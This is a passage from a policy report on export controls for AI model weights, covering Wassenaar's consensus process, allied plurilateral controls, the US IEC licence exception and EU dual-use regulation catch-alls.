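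As with the sonar network, sending the new weights without the code would probably not avoid the controls. The weights could well qualify as technology under 4E001.a, as information for producing or using the controlled package, or under 4E001.c. Weights trained for this one purpose are much more "specific" than those of a general model. If the customer is an armed force, Wassenaar's Munitions List may also apply, because ML21 includes software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations.

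Some products fall between these two cases. Many AI security tools consist of an unmodified general model and a separate program that gives it tasks, runs the code it writes and sends the results to a target. If that program was specially designed to deliver intrusion software, 4D004 covers the program but not necessarily the model. The exporter would then need a licence for the program, which is small and easy to rewrite, but perhaps not for the model, which is hard to replace.

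A developer might also make a version of its general model that no longer refuses requests for exploits, and give it to selected security firms. Removing the refusals modifies the model, but whether it is a modification "for" generating intrusion software depends on how the change is described, because the model could already write exploits and the developer has only stopped blocking them. An authority that looked at the purpose of the change would have a reasonable case for requiring a licence, and a stronger one if the developer had advertised the version for offensive testing.

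### What the exemptions would release

BIS confirms in its guidance that publishing an intrusion tool frees it from export controls, as it does for other items. A company that needs a licence to send an attack model to one foreign customer could therefore put it online for everyone without a licence.

The 2017 exemptions are of limited use for models. They apply only to technology, so they do not exempt a model that counts as software under 4D004. If the weights count as technology, the exemptions apply only when the exporter is taking part in disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an incident. Telling a foreign software maker about a flaw that a model has found easily qualifies, but handing over the whole model does not, because the recipient can use it on any system for years. Under the guidance, routine sharing for general research does not count as vulnerability disclosure or incident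 response if it is unconnected with a specific vulnerability or incident.

In the United States, License Exception ACE ("Authorized Cybersecurity Exports") also lets companies send the listed tools to most countries without applying for a licence. It excludes embargoed destinations, government customers in a long list of countries, and most private customers in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. Even there, banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies can usually receive the tools, as can private recipients who need them to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for the exception and about 50 would need a licence. These figures are rough because no trade statistics existed for the new entries, so BIS based them on general data on technology exports.

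Exporters cannot use the ACE exception for a model built for attack if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use it on a system without the owner's permission. Under ACE, they could therefore send the tuned model to a German security firm that tests its clients' networks, but not to a German intelligence agency that wanted it for spying, even though Germany is a close ally.

BIS's guidance also says that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, and the same reasoning fits a model that customers use remotely. That reasoning and License Exception ACE would have made the intrusion entries a poor basis for the June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models, even if officials could have shown that the models met the entries' "specially designed" test. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI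 Models* (2026) reports that the order relied instead on the risk of use by foreign military intelligence and on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies.

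## Why is it hard to add AI models to a consensus list?

The best-known obstacle to listing AI models is that any one of Wassenaar's 42 members can block a new entry, and Russia has blocked several since 2022. Even a change that nobody opposes takes about 20 months to get from a proposal into EU law, and AI models improve a great deal in that time. Members would also have to agree on a property that exporters can measure and that separates dangerous models from ordinary ones.

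### From a proposal to a law

Only a member state can propose a change to the list, though the idea often comes from a company or a defence ministry. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes the yearly cycle as it worked in the early 2010s. The state fills in a form with thirteen sections, which include the current text, the proposed text and a technical justification. It also states whether countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement can supply the item, whether governments can control it in practice, and whether another regime already controls it. These questions reflect the arrangement's criteria for selecting dual-use items, which also include whether the item is a key or major element of military capabilities and whether members can specify it clearly and objectively.

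The sponsoring state usually uploads its proposal to a secure system in early March, giving the others about three months to work out a position. In June the Experts Group, the body that deals with the lists, meets for two weeks. It considers about 60 proposals in an average year. Members settle some quickly, form technical working groups for the harder ones, and sometimes offer counter-proposals. A poll at the end of the meeting shows where each state stands. Over the summer, governments negotiate wording and numbers in informal meetings and in pairs. The Experts Group meets again in the autumn and sends any agreed text to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, which normally takes place in December. If the experts cannot agree, members either drop the proposal or look at it again the following year. Under an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under consideration for three years,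 after which its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it.

According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, its plenary takes all decisions by consensus, so a proposal with 41 supporters and one opponent fails. The opponent's reason can be unrelated to the item. *Revising Export Control Lists* reports that several states have blocked every change in a given year to make a wider political point. Corrections and deletions also require consensus, so one member can keep a badly chosen threshold on the list.

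After the plenary, each state has to change its own law. Countries that refer to the Wassenaar list can do this at once, while others need almost a year to adapt the text to a different list or translate it. Expertise France, the French agency for technical cooperation, notes that the EU has to translate its texts into 24 languages.

### What Russia has blocked

Russia and Ukraine are both members of Wassenaar. Members have agreed on additions to the list since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, though it has become common since then to describe Wassenaar as paralysed. A law firm's 2025 article on Mondaq, a legal news site, overstates this when it says that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" to the list.

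Because of the pandemic, the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2022 plenary was its first since 2019. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and an updated entry on high-performance computers. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) adds equipment for making certain electronic components. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing metal powders used in advanced 3D printing. The chair's statement for 2025 is the first of the four to mention no new controls, only updates, clarifications and deletions. The statements give examples rather than full lists, so they may omit small additions.

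Most of the proposals that failed concerned newer technologies with large commercial and strategic value. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* reports that members could not agree in 2023 on any controls for key emerging technologies, despite several years of discussion. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technologies. The negotiations are confidential, so the evidence is a public remark by Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls. The Dutch trade minister planned to propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment but said in advance that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block them. The problem persisted in 2025. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto, which led more states and the EU to adopt the controls on their own.

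Proposals in the same field of technology sometimes have different outcomes. In 2024, members agreed on controls for the metal powders used in 3D printing, while other controls in that field ended up on national lists. Still, a proposal on AI models would resemble the failed proposals on quantum computers much more than the successful one on submarine motors, because it would concern a technology that Russia wants and in which its opponents lead.

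Other members cannot easily remove Russia. A think-tank report quoted by the trade journal WorldECR (2024) says that Russia would neither vote for its own expulsion nor leave, because it values its international status in the arrangement and its ability to block proposals that could harm it. A Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) also accuses Russia of having obstructed the admission of new members for some time.

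No government seems to have announced a proposal on AI models. In June 2026, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI named quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing as the emerging technologies that members had discussed, and did not mention AI models. Members exchange proposals on a secure system, so one may have submitted a proposal privately. The arrangement's next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 5 December.

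Some of the difficulty comes from the United States and its allies, not only from Russia. According to Bromley and Maletta, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and sharply reduced its staff's contacts with foreign governments. American companies develop many of the most capable closed-weight models, so an entry covering those models would be hard to draft without American experts. When the United States pressed for a change to the intrusion-software entries, its allies were among those who rejected most of it in 2016.

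The Australia Group, the chemical and biological regime, is a rough comparison because it also decides by consensus but does not include Russia. In 2022 its plenary heard a guest speaker on the risks of using AI in drug discovery, according to SIPRI. Four years later its members were still discussing AI and had announced no entry for models. Nobody outside the group knows whether a member proposed one, so this is weak evidence of how such a proposal would fare. But it suggests that governments may not be ready to write an entry even without a Russian veto.

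### The delay in numbers

EU law has followed Wassenaar's decisions with a consistent delay. The dates in the table come from the chair's statements, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the University of Liège, and AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

| Wassenaar plenary ended | Decisions in force in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|
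| 30 November 2023 | 8 November 2024 | 11.3 months |
| 5 December 2024 | 15 November 2025 | 11.3 months |
| 4 December 2025 | 20 November 2026 | 11.5 months |

Most of this time passes before the Commission adopts the new list. In 2026 it announced the update on 14 September, more than nine months after the plenary.

Negotiations take additional time. If a state uploaded a proposal in early March 2025 and every other member accepted it that December, it would have taken about 20.5 months to become EU law on 20 November 2026. More than half of that time would have come after members reached consensus, so expelling Russia would not have shortened that part.

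METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 5.7 times in the 20.5 months between a government first proposing the entry and the entry taking effect, and the best models could then handle tasks about 50 times as long.

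According to METR, the longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models by November 2026. That is a 27-fold increase, not a 50-fold one, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later one comes from newer and harder tasks.

The calculation assumes that the March deadline still applies, that the proposal succeeds in its first year and that the doubling time stays constant. It also uses the EU's pace, and some countries are faster. According to the Mondaq article, Britain announced in March 2025 that it expected to adopt the December 2024 changes that spring. If a state's law took effect five months after the plenary, the cycle would last about 14 months and the increase would be about 15-fold. At the EU's pace, but with twice METR's doubling time, the increase would be about sevenfold. A proposal that took all three permitted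 years would add two years to the cycle, and nobody can extrapolate AI progress that far with much confidence.

In the 1990s, a change to the entry on computers took about two years from proposal to national law, and *Revising Export Control Lists* says that a computer's performance was likely to double in that time. Officials therefore had to guess what limit would not catch ordinary commercial machines when it came into force. An ability-based entry for AI models would require them to guess about several doublings instead of one.

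These numbers do not measure danger. A model that can work on a programming task for 27 hours is not 27 times as useful to a weapons designer as a one-hour model, and progress in biology or targeting may be faster or slower than in software. If members had chosen to control every model with a time horizon above one hour, the entry would still have covered the strongest models in November 2026, but also many weaker ones, including models that companies use for routine work. Members could raise the threshold only through another cycle, again with the consent of all 42. The entry also would not have required a licence to send the weights abroad during the 20 months before it took effect.

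Wassenaar members can adopt text they are unsure about by attaching a "validity note", a sunset clause for a single entry. They do this when the wording must change immediately but they have not had time to consider all its effects. Three such notes were active in 2012, covering a type of laser, equipment for intercepting mobile communications, and a category of information security. A validity note would suit a threshold for AI models because it would force members to reconsider the number. But if the entry lapsed unless everyone agreed to renew it, a single state could end the control by refusing.

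### Nothing agreed to measure

Even if Russia left and national laws changed, members would still have to define which models they want to control. According to *Revising Export Control Lists*, a good definition has to be understandable to everyone who uses the list and specific enough to exclude harmless items, without being so detailed that it serves as a blueprint. It should also stay valid for at least as long as it takes members to revise it.

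Computers show how hard this can be even for hardware. In 1954 the list of COCOM, Wassenaar's predecessor, covered all electronic computers other than office calculating machines. As civilian uses grew, officials tried definitions based on processing power, memory structure and the connections between machines, but new designs repeatedly got around them. COCOM finally settled on "composite theoretical performance", a measure officials had invented for the purpose. No company used it, so manufacturers had to take extra measurements to find out whether they needed a licence. Wassenaar inherited the measure. Later, when many computers could be linked into one large system, controlling a single powerful machine became much less useful. Members kept an entry for computers but turned their attention to the software that connects them.

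An AI model is even harder to define for a control list. A file of weights has a size, and its developer can estimate the computation used to train it, which is the usual candidate for a threshold, but neither figure measures what the model can do. Tests of ability come closer to what governments worry about, but the results depend on the tasks chosen and the tools available to the model, and testers can miss some abilities. *Revising Export Control Lists* describes a similar difficulty with new organisms, which may prove harmful only after people have distributed and used them. By the time users discover what a model can do, its developer may already have exported it.

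Defining models by their purpose would avoid the need to measure them, but Wassenaar's guidance is to avoid "subjective" controls, which treat the same item differently depending on its use. The "specially designed" entries depart from this guidance, but they do not cover general-purpose models, for which a new entry is most needed.

The difficulty is political as well as technical, because members would have to agree on what they want to prevent. This is easier for three of the regimes, because international treaties ban chemical and biological weapons and restrict the spread of nuclear ones. Members of the Australia Group, for example, can ask whether an item would help somebody make a weapon that they have all renounced. Wassenaar has no equivalent for conventional arms. Its members buy and sell advanced weapons, and *Revising Export Control Lists* describes controls in this field as a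 way to monitor trade more than to stop it. Many members want their own forces to have models that plan logistics, select targets or search surveillance footage. The arrangement's stated aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms leaves plenty of room for disagreement about such models.

METI's committee writes that listing takes so long partly because governments find it harder to agree on how emerging technologies will affect security as innovation speeds up. An entry limited to models that help people make nerve agents or pathogens might therefore find support more easily than one for advanced models in general, because a norm against chemical and biological weapons already exists. Officials would still have to decide how to treat a general-purpose model that can help with nerve agents but also has thousands of other uses.

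Opponents can also cite the criterion on foreign availability. China is not a member of Wassenaar, and Chinese companies publish capable models for anyone to download. A government that wanted to protect its own developers could argue that listing a comparable model would cost them sales without preventing anyone from getting similar capabilities. This argument would not apply to a control limited to models well ahead of anything available elsewhere, but that lead may be gone by the time the entry takes effect.

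Waiting for a clearer definition also has drawbacks. *Revising Export Control Lists* points out that a technology becomes easier to define as it gets closer to production, but by then it may have a large commercial market, or other states may have learned to make it. Both have already happened with AI models, which have not become much easier to define.

### The case for consensus anyway

Slow agreement among many states gives a control list wider reach than a quick decision by a few. György Molnár, who heads the arrangement's secretariat, calls its control lists "a global standard" and a public good in *General Debate Statement* (2026). The secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside the arrangement, and any government can copy the lists. Molnár has an interest in praising them, but SIPRI's researchers, who are quite critical of how the regimes work, agree that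 many non-members use them as a main reference. An entry for model weights would therefore reach well beyond the 42 members without separate negotiations with each country.

Wide adoption matters particularly for weights because developers place copies in foreign data centres, where the host country's law helps determine whether anyone may send them on. If only the developer's home country controls weights, it has to rely on licence conditions or try to enforce its own rules abroad. With a common list entry, the host country would have its own duty to require a licence for the next transfer.

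Common rules also benefit exporters. METI's committee warns that if states turn to unilateral measures and apply their laws abroad, controls become less effective and companies can no longer predict what they will need a licence for. A developer in a country with strict rules also loses customers to competitors elsewhere, and the technology spreads anyway. Common rules reduce both problems and are easier to defend to countries outside the regimes. Bromley and Maletta stress that the regimes' controls do not name target countries and are based on shared security reasons. They fear that if states use export controls to gain an advantage in trade disputes, other governments will stop treating the controls as legitimate and retaliate with their own.

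These arguments hold for a good entry that members adopt, but they are less persuasive as a reason to wait for one. Even with a common entry, a customer refused by one member could still turn to another. METI's committee notes that China and Israel both have sensitive technology and are outside the arrangement, and a common entry would not stop their companies from competing. The most capable closed models also have few possible suppliers. A few governments acting together could cover most of those suppliers, whereas a control on machine tools needs many more participants to be worthwhile.

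The stronger argument for keeping the process is that even failed proposals get useful scrutiny. Officials from rival and allied states spend months checking how a definition would apply to each other's industries, and they find faults that a single government would miss. Bromley and Maletta observe that Wassenaar gave states a place to discuss the controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that they later adopted nationally. If another member vetoed a government's proposal on model weights, that government would still have a text that dozens of others had examined, and a good idea of which of them were willing to enact it.

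## What have allies done without consensus?

In 2024 a group of Wassenaar members began writing nearly identical controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other new technologies into their own laws, without waiting for Russia to agree. The EU and Britain have since gathered these controls into a common list, and the United States has a largely matching set. The controls cover chips suited to training AI models, but none lists a trained model.

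This practice is often called "Wassenaar minus one". *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that American and EU officials discussed the idea in January 2024, considering whether to expel Russia from the arrangement or carry on without Russia's participation. Russia is still a member, so in practice the phrase now means the second option. Lawyers also use the term "plurilateral" controls, which Covington's *US implements plurilateral export controls framework and additional controls* (2024) defines as controls that the United States and its allies adopt outside a multilateral regime.

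### From national lists to a common one

The Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for some chipmaking equipment in June 2023, according to Mondaq. France followed in February 2024 with controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. Britain's controls took effect on 1 April. They also covered additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, and applied to exports to every country, according to Cooley's *UK Introduces Export Controls for Emerging Technologies* (2024). Canada acted in June and Italy in July. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan expanded their controls on three consecutive days in September, and Norway followed in October.

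The timing suggests coordination, and the US government confirmed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) states that the technologies had "reached broad technical agreement among our international partners". Each government still had to adopt the controls under its own law, and none could stop another from doing so.

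Within the EU, the controls at first existed only on the lists of individual member states. The EU added them to its common list on 15 November 2025, after all member states had told the Commission that they accepted the commitments. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the common list had never before included items the regimes had not agreed on. These items are numbered in the 500 series, and Britain adopted the same numbers a month later. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice from the British licensing authority, lists 17 entries that Britain already had under other numbers and six that it added.

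Acting without Russia did not produce a common list quickly. More than 21 months passed between the French controls and the EU's, slightly longer than an uncontested proposal takes to get through Wassenaar and into EU law. But individual countries didn't have to wait for the slowest one, so by the time the EU list changed, exporters in several of the main supplier countries had needed licences for a year or more.

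### What the allied entries cover

The American entries mostly use the same numbers with a 9 in place of the 5, because the United States already used its 500s for firearms and spacecraft. The last column below shows how many other countries the United States recognised as having an equivalent control by 2 December 2024. The counts come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

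| Item | EU and UK entry | US entry | Countries recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 4A506 | 4A906 | 14 |
| Chips that work at very low temperatures | 3A501.a.15 | 3A901.a | 13 |
| Cooling systems for quantum computers | 3A504 | 3A904 | 6 |
| Dry etching equipment for chips | 3B501.k | 3B001.c.1.a and c.1.c | 14 |
| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | 3B501.l | 3B001.q | 5 |
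| Scanning electron microscopes | 3B503 | 3B903 | 14 |
| Software that extracts a chip's layout | 3D507 | 3D907 | 14 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | 3E505 | 3E905 | 13 |
| Metal 3D printers | 2B510 | 2B910 | 5 |

Most of the entries describe hardware with properties that an engineer can measure, while there is no equally settled way to measure what an AI model can do. *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a set of slides on the EU's reforms, gives some of the hardware thresholds. Whether a quantum computer is covered depends on its number of qubits, the machine's basic units of information, and on the error rate of a standard operation between two of them. A cooling system needs a licence if it can provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. A chipmaking machine that uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer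 needs one if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres.

The European list also has an entry for certain advanced chips (3A501.a.16) and one for computers that contain them (4A507). The earlier British version of the chip entry targeted the processors "most suitable for AI training", according to Mondaq. The United States controls AI chips under a separate entry, 3A090, which is outside the 900 series.

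The EU extended the list again on 20 November 2026. AEB reports additions to the 500-series entries 3A501 and 3B501, including more integrated circuits, equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium on wafers, and equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography. The update also added "certain libraries" to the information security category, where the term more likely means cryptographic code than a collection of data or a model.

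### Whether any entry covers a trained model

The descriptions of these entries, including those for software and technology, do not mention trained models or their weights. As with the older Wassenaar entries, a model could be covered only through its connection to something else on the list.

The software entry 3D507 comes closest to covering model weights. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* describes it as covering software designed to extract "GDSII" or equivalent layout data. GDSII is a file format for chip layouts, so such software helps someone reconstruct a competitor's design. If a company trained a neural network to turn microscope images of a chip into such a file, the network and its code would fit the description well. A general-purpose model that could do the same work with prompting would not fit, because it wasn't designed for that purpose.

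Entry 3E505 covers technology for developing or producing chips that use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. A chipmaker might train a model on its own production records to find settings that raise the share of working chips. The weights could then be information "required" for production in the legal sense, just as the sonar network's weights could be required for a listed sonar. Similarly, the software and technology lines of the quantum entries cover the development and production of certain listed components, so they might cover a network that designs qubit circuits. A network that only corrects errors while the computer is running would fit less easily, since that is use rather than development or production.

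The 2025 update also added "algorithms" to the examples of technical data in the EU's definition of technology. This slightly strengthens the argument that parts of an AI system can be technology, although a weights file is a set of numbers rather than a procedure, as an algorithm is. The wider definition does not itself create a control, because some entry must still cover the technology concerned.

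### The American exception for equivalent controls

On 6 September 2024 the United States added 18 entries to its export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence to export the listed items to any country, including allies. A new exception, License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls"), rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls by removing that requirement for them.

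A country qualifies by adopting national controls whose technical parameters "substantially align" with the American ones. It does not have to sign a treaty or join an organisation. BIS compares the rules and adds the country to a published table, one item at a time. Exporters can then send that item to the country, or between countries listed for it, without applying for a licence.

The table lists which countries qualify for each item, so it shows how closely the allies had aligned. By December 2024, it included 14 countries, but only Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for every item. Japan qualified for quantum computers but not metal 3D printers, and Spain qualified for quantum computers but not the associated software. South Korea, one of the world's main chipmaking countries, was not in the table. These figures are two years old, and the EU's common list should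 have since closed many of the gaps between its members.

A country that does not qualify can still receive the items under licence. BIS presumes approval for a group made up mostly of Wassenaar members, presumes denial for countries such as China and Russia, and decides other applications case by case. For an ally, the exception therefore mainly saves paperwork and delay. This modest incentive probably works best for governments that already want the control.

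The rule also addressed US quantum companies' heavy reliance on foreign researchers, a problem AI developers would recognise. Temporary residents receive more than half of the related degrees awarded in the United States, so an ordinary deemed-export requirement would have forced companies to seek licences for many of their staff. BIS instead issued a general licence for sharing quantum software and technology with employees from countries of concern. Companies must report each year on what they share, and within 30 days if such an employee leaves. The government learns who has access without approving each person in advance. A control on model weights could use the same arrangement, though a report would come too late to stop an employee who had already copied the file.

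The United States kept its January 2025 control on model weights outside this framework and gave it a separate country list. The exception already covers software and technology as well as hardware. To use it for weights, the United States would first need a new entry with parameters that allies could match, because it has rescinded the January 2025 entry.

### The Russia sanctions coalition

Allies had already coordinated export controls on a larger scale after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The European Commission counts 39 members in the resulting coalition: the 27 EU states, Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. All have adopted substantially similar controls, which aim to cut Russia and Belarus off from the goods, technology and software that sustain the war.

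The group of partner countries came together very quickly. A table of them in the US regulations, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, cites a notice of 3 March 2022 for at least 19 countries, a week after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began. Wassenaar's next plenary was not until that December.

The coalition has almost as many members as Wassenaar, but it includes Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips and is not a Wassenaar member. India and Turkey belong to Wassenaar but not to the coalition. A group formed for a particular purpose can include the suppliers that matter for it, even when diplomatic difficulties keep them out of older bodies.

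Its members also cooperate on enforcement. BIS has used customs codes to identify ordinary commercial goods that help Russia's military, including some too simple for any dual-use list. In September 2024, the G7 countries and the Commission issued joint guidance to help companies spot Russian attempts to evade the controls. But the EU was still adding items that year based on battlefield information, and targeting third-country companies that supplied Russia's arms industry. Goods kept reaching Russia through countries outside the coalition, even with 39 governments taking part.

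Model weights would be harder to control this way. A file sent over a network has no customs code and passes no border post. The coalition also had two named targets, and its members all opposed the war, so they did not need to agree on which buyers were dangerous. A control on weights would probably be aimed mainly at China, and the allies are much less united about China than about Russia.

### Proposals for a new regime

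Some organisations want to go further and set up a permanent body. According to CSIS, Technology Industries of Sweden and the Swedish Security and Defence Industry Association called for an EU export control regime separate from Wassenaar. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, asked only that Wassenaar members adopt the controls they had discussed there whether or not Russia vetoed them, which is roughly what happened.

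Junusova and Reinsch also describe a longer-term proposal for "mini-regimes" modelled on the G7. These would include important technology suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. The argument is that small groups share information more readily and decide faster. Existing ones, such as the AUKUS defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, are too narrow. CSIS attributes the idea to unnamed experts and does not say how members would vote or who could join. In the near term, the experts it cites favour licence exceptions like the American one, which together already work as an informal regime.

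Other countries may not accept a club of technology leaders as legitimate. Wassenaar's controls do not name a target, and its members include rivals and neutral states. Such a club would look more like a way for rich countries to keep their advantage, and some allied policy already supports that suspicion. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* reports on an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis, which concludes that governments increasingly see a need to match quantum export controls with investment in their own companies. That investment may be sensible, but it makes it harder to persuade Brazil or Indonesia that the controls are only about security.

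A new regime might also weaken Wassenaar. Governments have a limited number of specialists who can negotiate technical entries, so if the most advanced suppliers moved their work elsewhere, Wassenaar's list would gradually go out of date. Many countries outside the arrangement base their laws on that list. The allied controls have so far not caused an open break with Wassenaar. US law requires the government to keep seeking Wassenaar's agreement to the items it added in 2024, so formally those items remain proposals for the common list.

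National action also tends to produce divergent control lists. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU says smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, described a more serious weakness. Goods that one EU country controls can move freely to another that does not control them, and leave the EU from there. Machines have to travel this route by lorry, but a developer could send model weights to an office in another member state in a few hours. The 500 series has reduced this problem for the items it covers, but member states still keep their own lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a new collection of them in July 2026.

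The hardest objection to overcome may be that allies do not want to follow Washington. CSIS reports that European governments see controls that explicitly target China as a provocation and a threat to trade, and that they want assurance that a new group would not mainly benefit American companies. According to the European Commission, China was the largest destination for individual dual-use licences from EU countries in 2024, at €9.6 billion or 36 per cent of the total, followed by the United States at 10 per cent. Washington did persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict some chipmaking equipment in 2023, but its own controls went considerably further the following year.

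Europe has less reason to resist controls on model weights than controls on machinery, because European companies sell China far more machinery than closed-weight models. But most leading closed models are American, so European governments would be helping to protect another country's companies and might reasonably ask for secure access to the models in return.

### Why models are missing

The European updates of 2025 and 2026 and the American table of equivalent controls record no allied agreement on models, as opposed to chips. In late 2024, CSIS mentioned an effort to bring "highly advanced artificial intelligence applications" into Wassenaar's framework, but did not say who was behind it or what it would cover. Mondaq's 2025 article predicted more allied controls on AI, without distinguishing models from hardware. Governments may have discussed models in private.

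One likely reason is that "Wassenaar minus one" has relied on technical work done at Wassenaar. When consensus failed there, like-minded governments could still adopt the technical text they had already discussed as national controls. No government is known to have proposed a control on model weights at Wassenaar. Allies could borrow from the text the United States published on its own in January 2025, but they would have to do the joint technical work that Wassenaar's experts had already done for the other technologies.

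## What does EU law cover, and how could it be extended?

The EU's common control list has no entry for the weights of trained AI models, so a European developer can usually send a general-purpose model abroad without a licence. A national authority can require a licence if it has reason to worry about how somebody will use the model. The EU could add weights to the list without waiting for Russia to agree at Wassenaar, as it did with quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. In practice, all 27 member states would have to agree.

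The governing law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). Its Annex I, the common control list, has more than 1,800 items, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Exporting any of them requires a licence, which the regulation calls an authorisation. A licence from one member state is valid throughout the Union.

### What counts as an export

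Sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory counts as an export, and so does making it available electronically to people there. A company therefore exports a weights file if it lets an engineer in Singapore open the file on a server in Paris, just as it would by uploading the file to Singapore. The exporter is whoever decides to send the file or give access to it.

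This part of the definition mentions only software and technology, so the dispute over how to classify weights has practical consequences. If weights were neither, sending them over a network would not be an export, and the catch-all controls would not apply either, because they too depend on an export. Developers could seldom use this argument except for updates that contain only new weights, because weights packaged with their code are software.

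The definition does not cover a foreign employee opening the file inside the EU, which American or Japanese rules might treat as a deemed export. The EU's nearest equivalent is its control on technical assistance, which includes help given to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. But that control mainly applies to listed items that may be intended for weapons or certain military uses.

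Most dual-use items move freely within the EU. Only the especially sensitive items in Annex IV always need a licence to move between member states. For other items, a member state can require a licence if three conditions are met: the sender or the authority knows that the final destination is outside the EU, a direct export would need a licence, and nobody will process the item on the way. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (May 2026) shows that 13 states and part of Belgium have taken up this option, but France, Italy and Spain have not. The condition about processing comes from customs law and suits physical goods. It is unclear whether fine-tuning a model in the second country would count as processing.

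Neither of the last two updates to Annex I added an entry for models. The November 2025 update (Delegated Regulation 2025/2003) came closest by adding "algorithms" to the examples of technical data. The November 2026 update (2026/2288) added chips with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times. AEB's summary of that update also lists power switches, position sensors, a ceramic powder and technology for gas turbine compressors, but does not mention trained models.

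### When the intended use triggers a licence

Weights can still need a licence in several ways without a list entry. The last row of the table shows how the EU could add one.

| Provision | Trigger | Who decides | Main limit for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Possible use in weapons of mass destruction, or certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo | The exporter's national authority | Nobody may know the use of a general model in advance |
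| Article 5 | Possible use in repression or serious human rights violations | The exporter's national authority | Applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance |
| Article 9 | Public security or human rights | Any member state, for exports under its authority | No published national entry names trained models |
| Article 10 | Another state's list covers the item, and its use may be of concern | The exporter's national authority | Some state must list weights first |
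| Article 17 | Member states accept a commitment in an export control regime | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No known commitment covers weights |

Article 4 is the general catch-all. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the authority has told it that the item may be intended for one of the specified uses. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence.

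Member states can go further and require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. Fifteen of them and parts of Belgium do so, according to the Commission's notice, but France, Germany and the Netherlands do not. If a Swedish developer suspected that a customer wanted its model for a nerve-agent programme, it would need a licence. A French developer with the same suspicion would need one only if the French authority contacted it, and would have no duty to report until it knew that the model was meant for such a programme. This difference matters because Mistral, one of Europe's best-known AI developers, is French.

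The provision on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is broad. It covers use "in connection with" their development, production, handling and even detection, whatever the destination. The military provision is much narrower. It applies only if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo, and military end-use means one of three things:

- incorporating the item into listed military equipment;
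- using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment;
- using unfinished products in a factory that makes it.

The drafters had hardware in mind. Installing weights in a military drone would count as incorporation, but none of the three descriptions clearly fits an army running a language model on ordinary office servers to analyse intelligence or plan supplies. A model that helped engineers design artillery might count as analytical equipment, though a file is not normally called equipment.

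The military catch-all also arguably does not apply to China. The regulation counts an arms embargo only if the Council of the EU, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council imposed it through a formal act, and the EU's embargo on China goes back to a political declaration by European leaders in 1989. The provision on weapons of mass destruction does apply to China.

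Licensing unlisted items is not unusual. In 2024, unlisted and "other" items together accounted for €3.2 billion, or 9 per cent of the value of individual licences. The figure for unlisted items alone is somewhat lower.

### Models for surveillance

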